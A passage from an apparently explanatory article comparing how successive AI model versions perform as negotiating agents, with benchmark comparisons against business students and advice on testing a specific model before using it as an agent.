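Newer models have already replaced nearly all of those in these comparisons, and a new version can differ sharply from the old one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored well below the business students and GPT-5 scored well above them, though GPT-5.2 scored slightly below GPT-5. Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, but the later Grok 4.1 Fast did not. A company may also sell a fast, cheap model and a slower, stronger one under the same family name, and the choice between them can matter more than the choice of company.

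Skill at finding good deals is the easiest trait to track across versions, because Zhu and colleagues tested old and new models on the same exercises. No comparable series exists for norm-based appeals. The 74% figure for Haiku 4.5 comes from a single measurement, in a game where the model talked mostly with copies of itself and another model labelled the messages. Someone choosing an agent would learn more by testing the exact model they intend to use in both roles, against several opponents, with and without a reproach added to otherwise identical offers.
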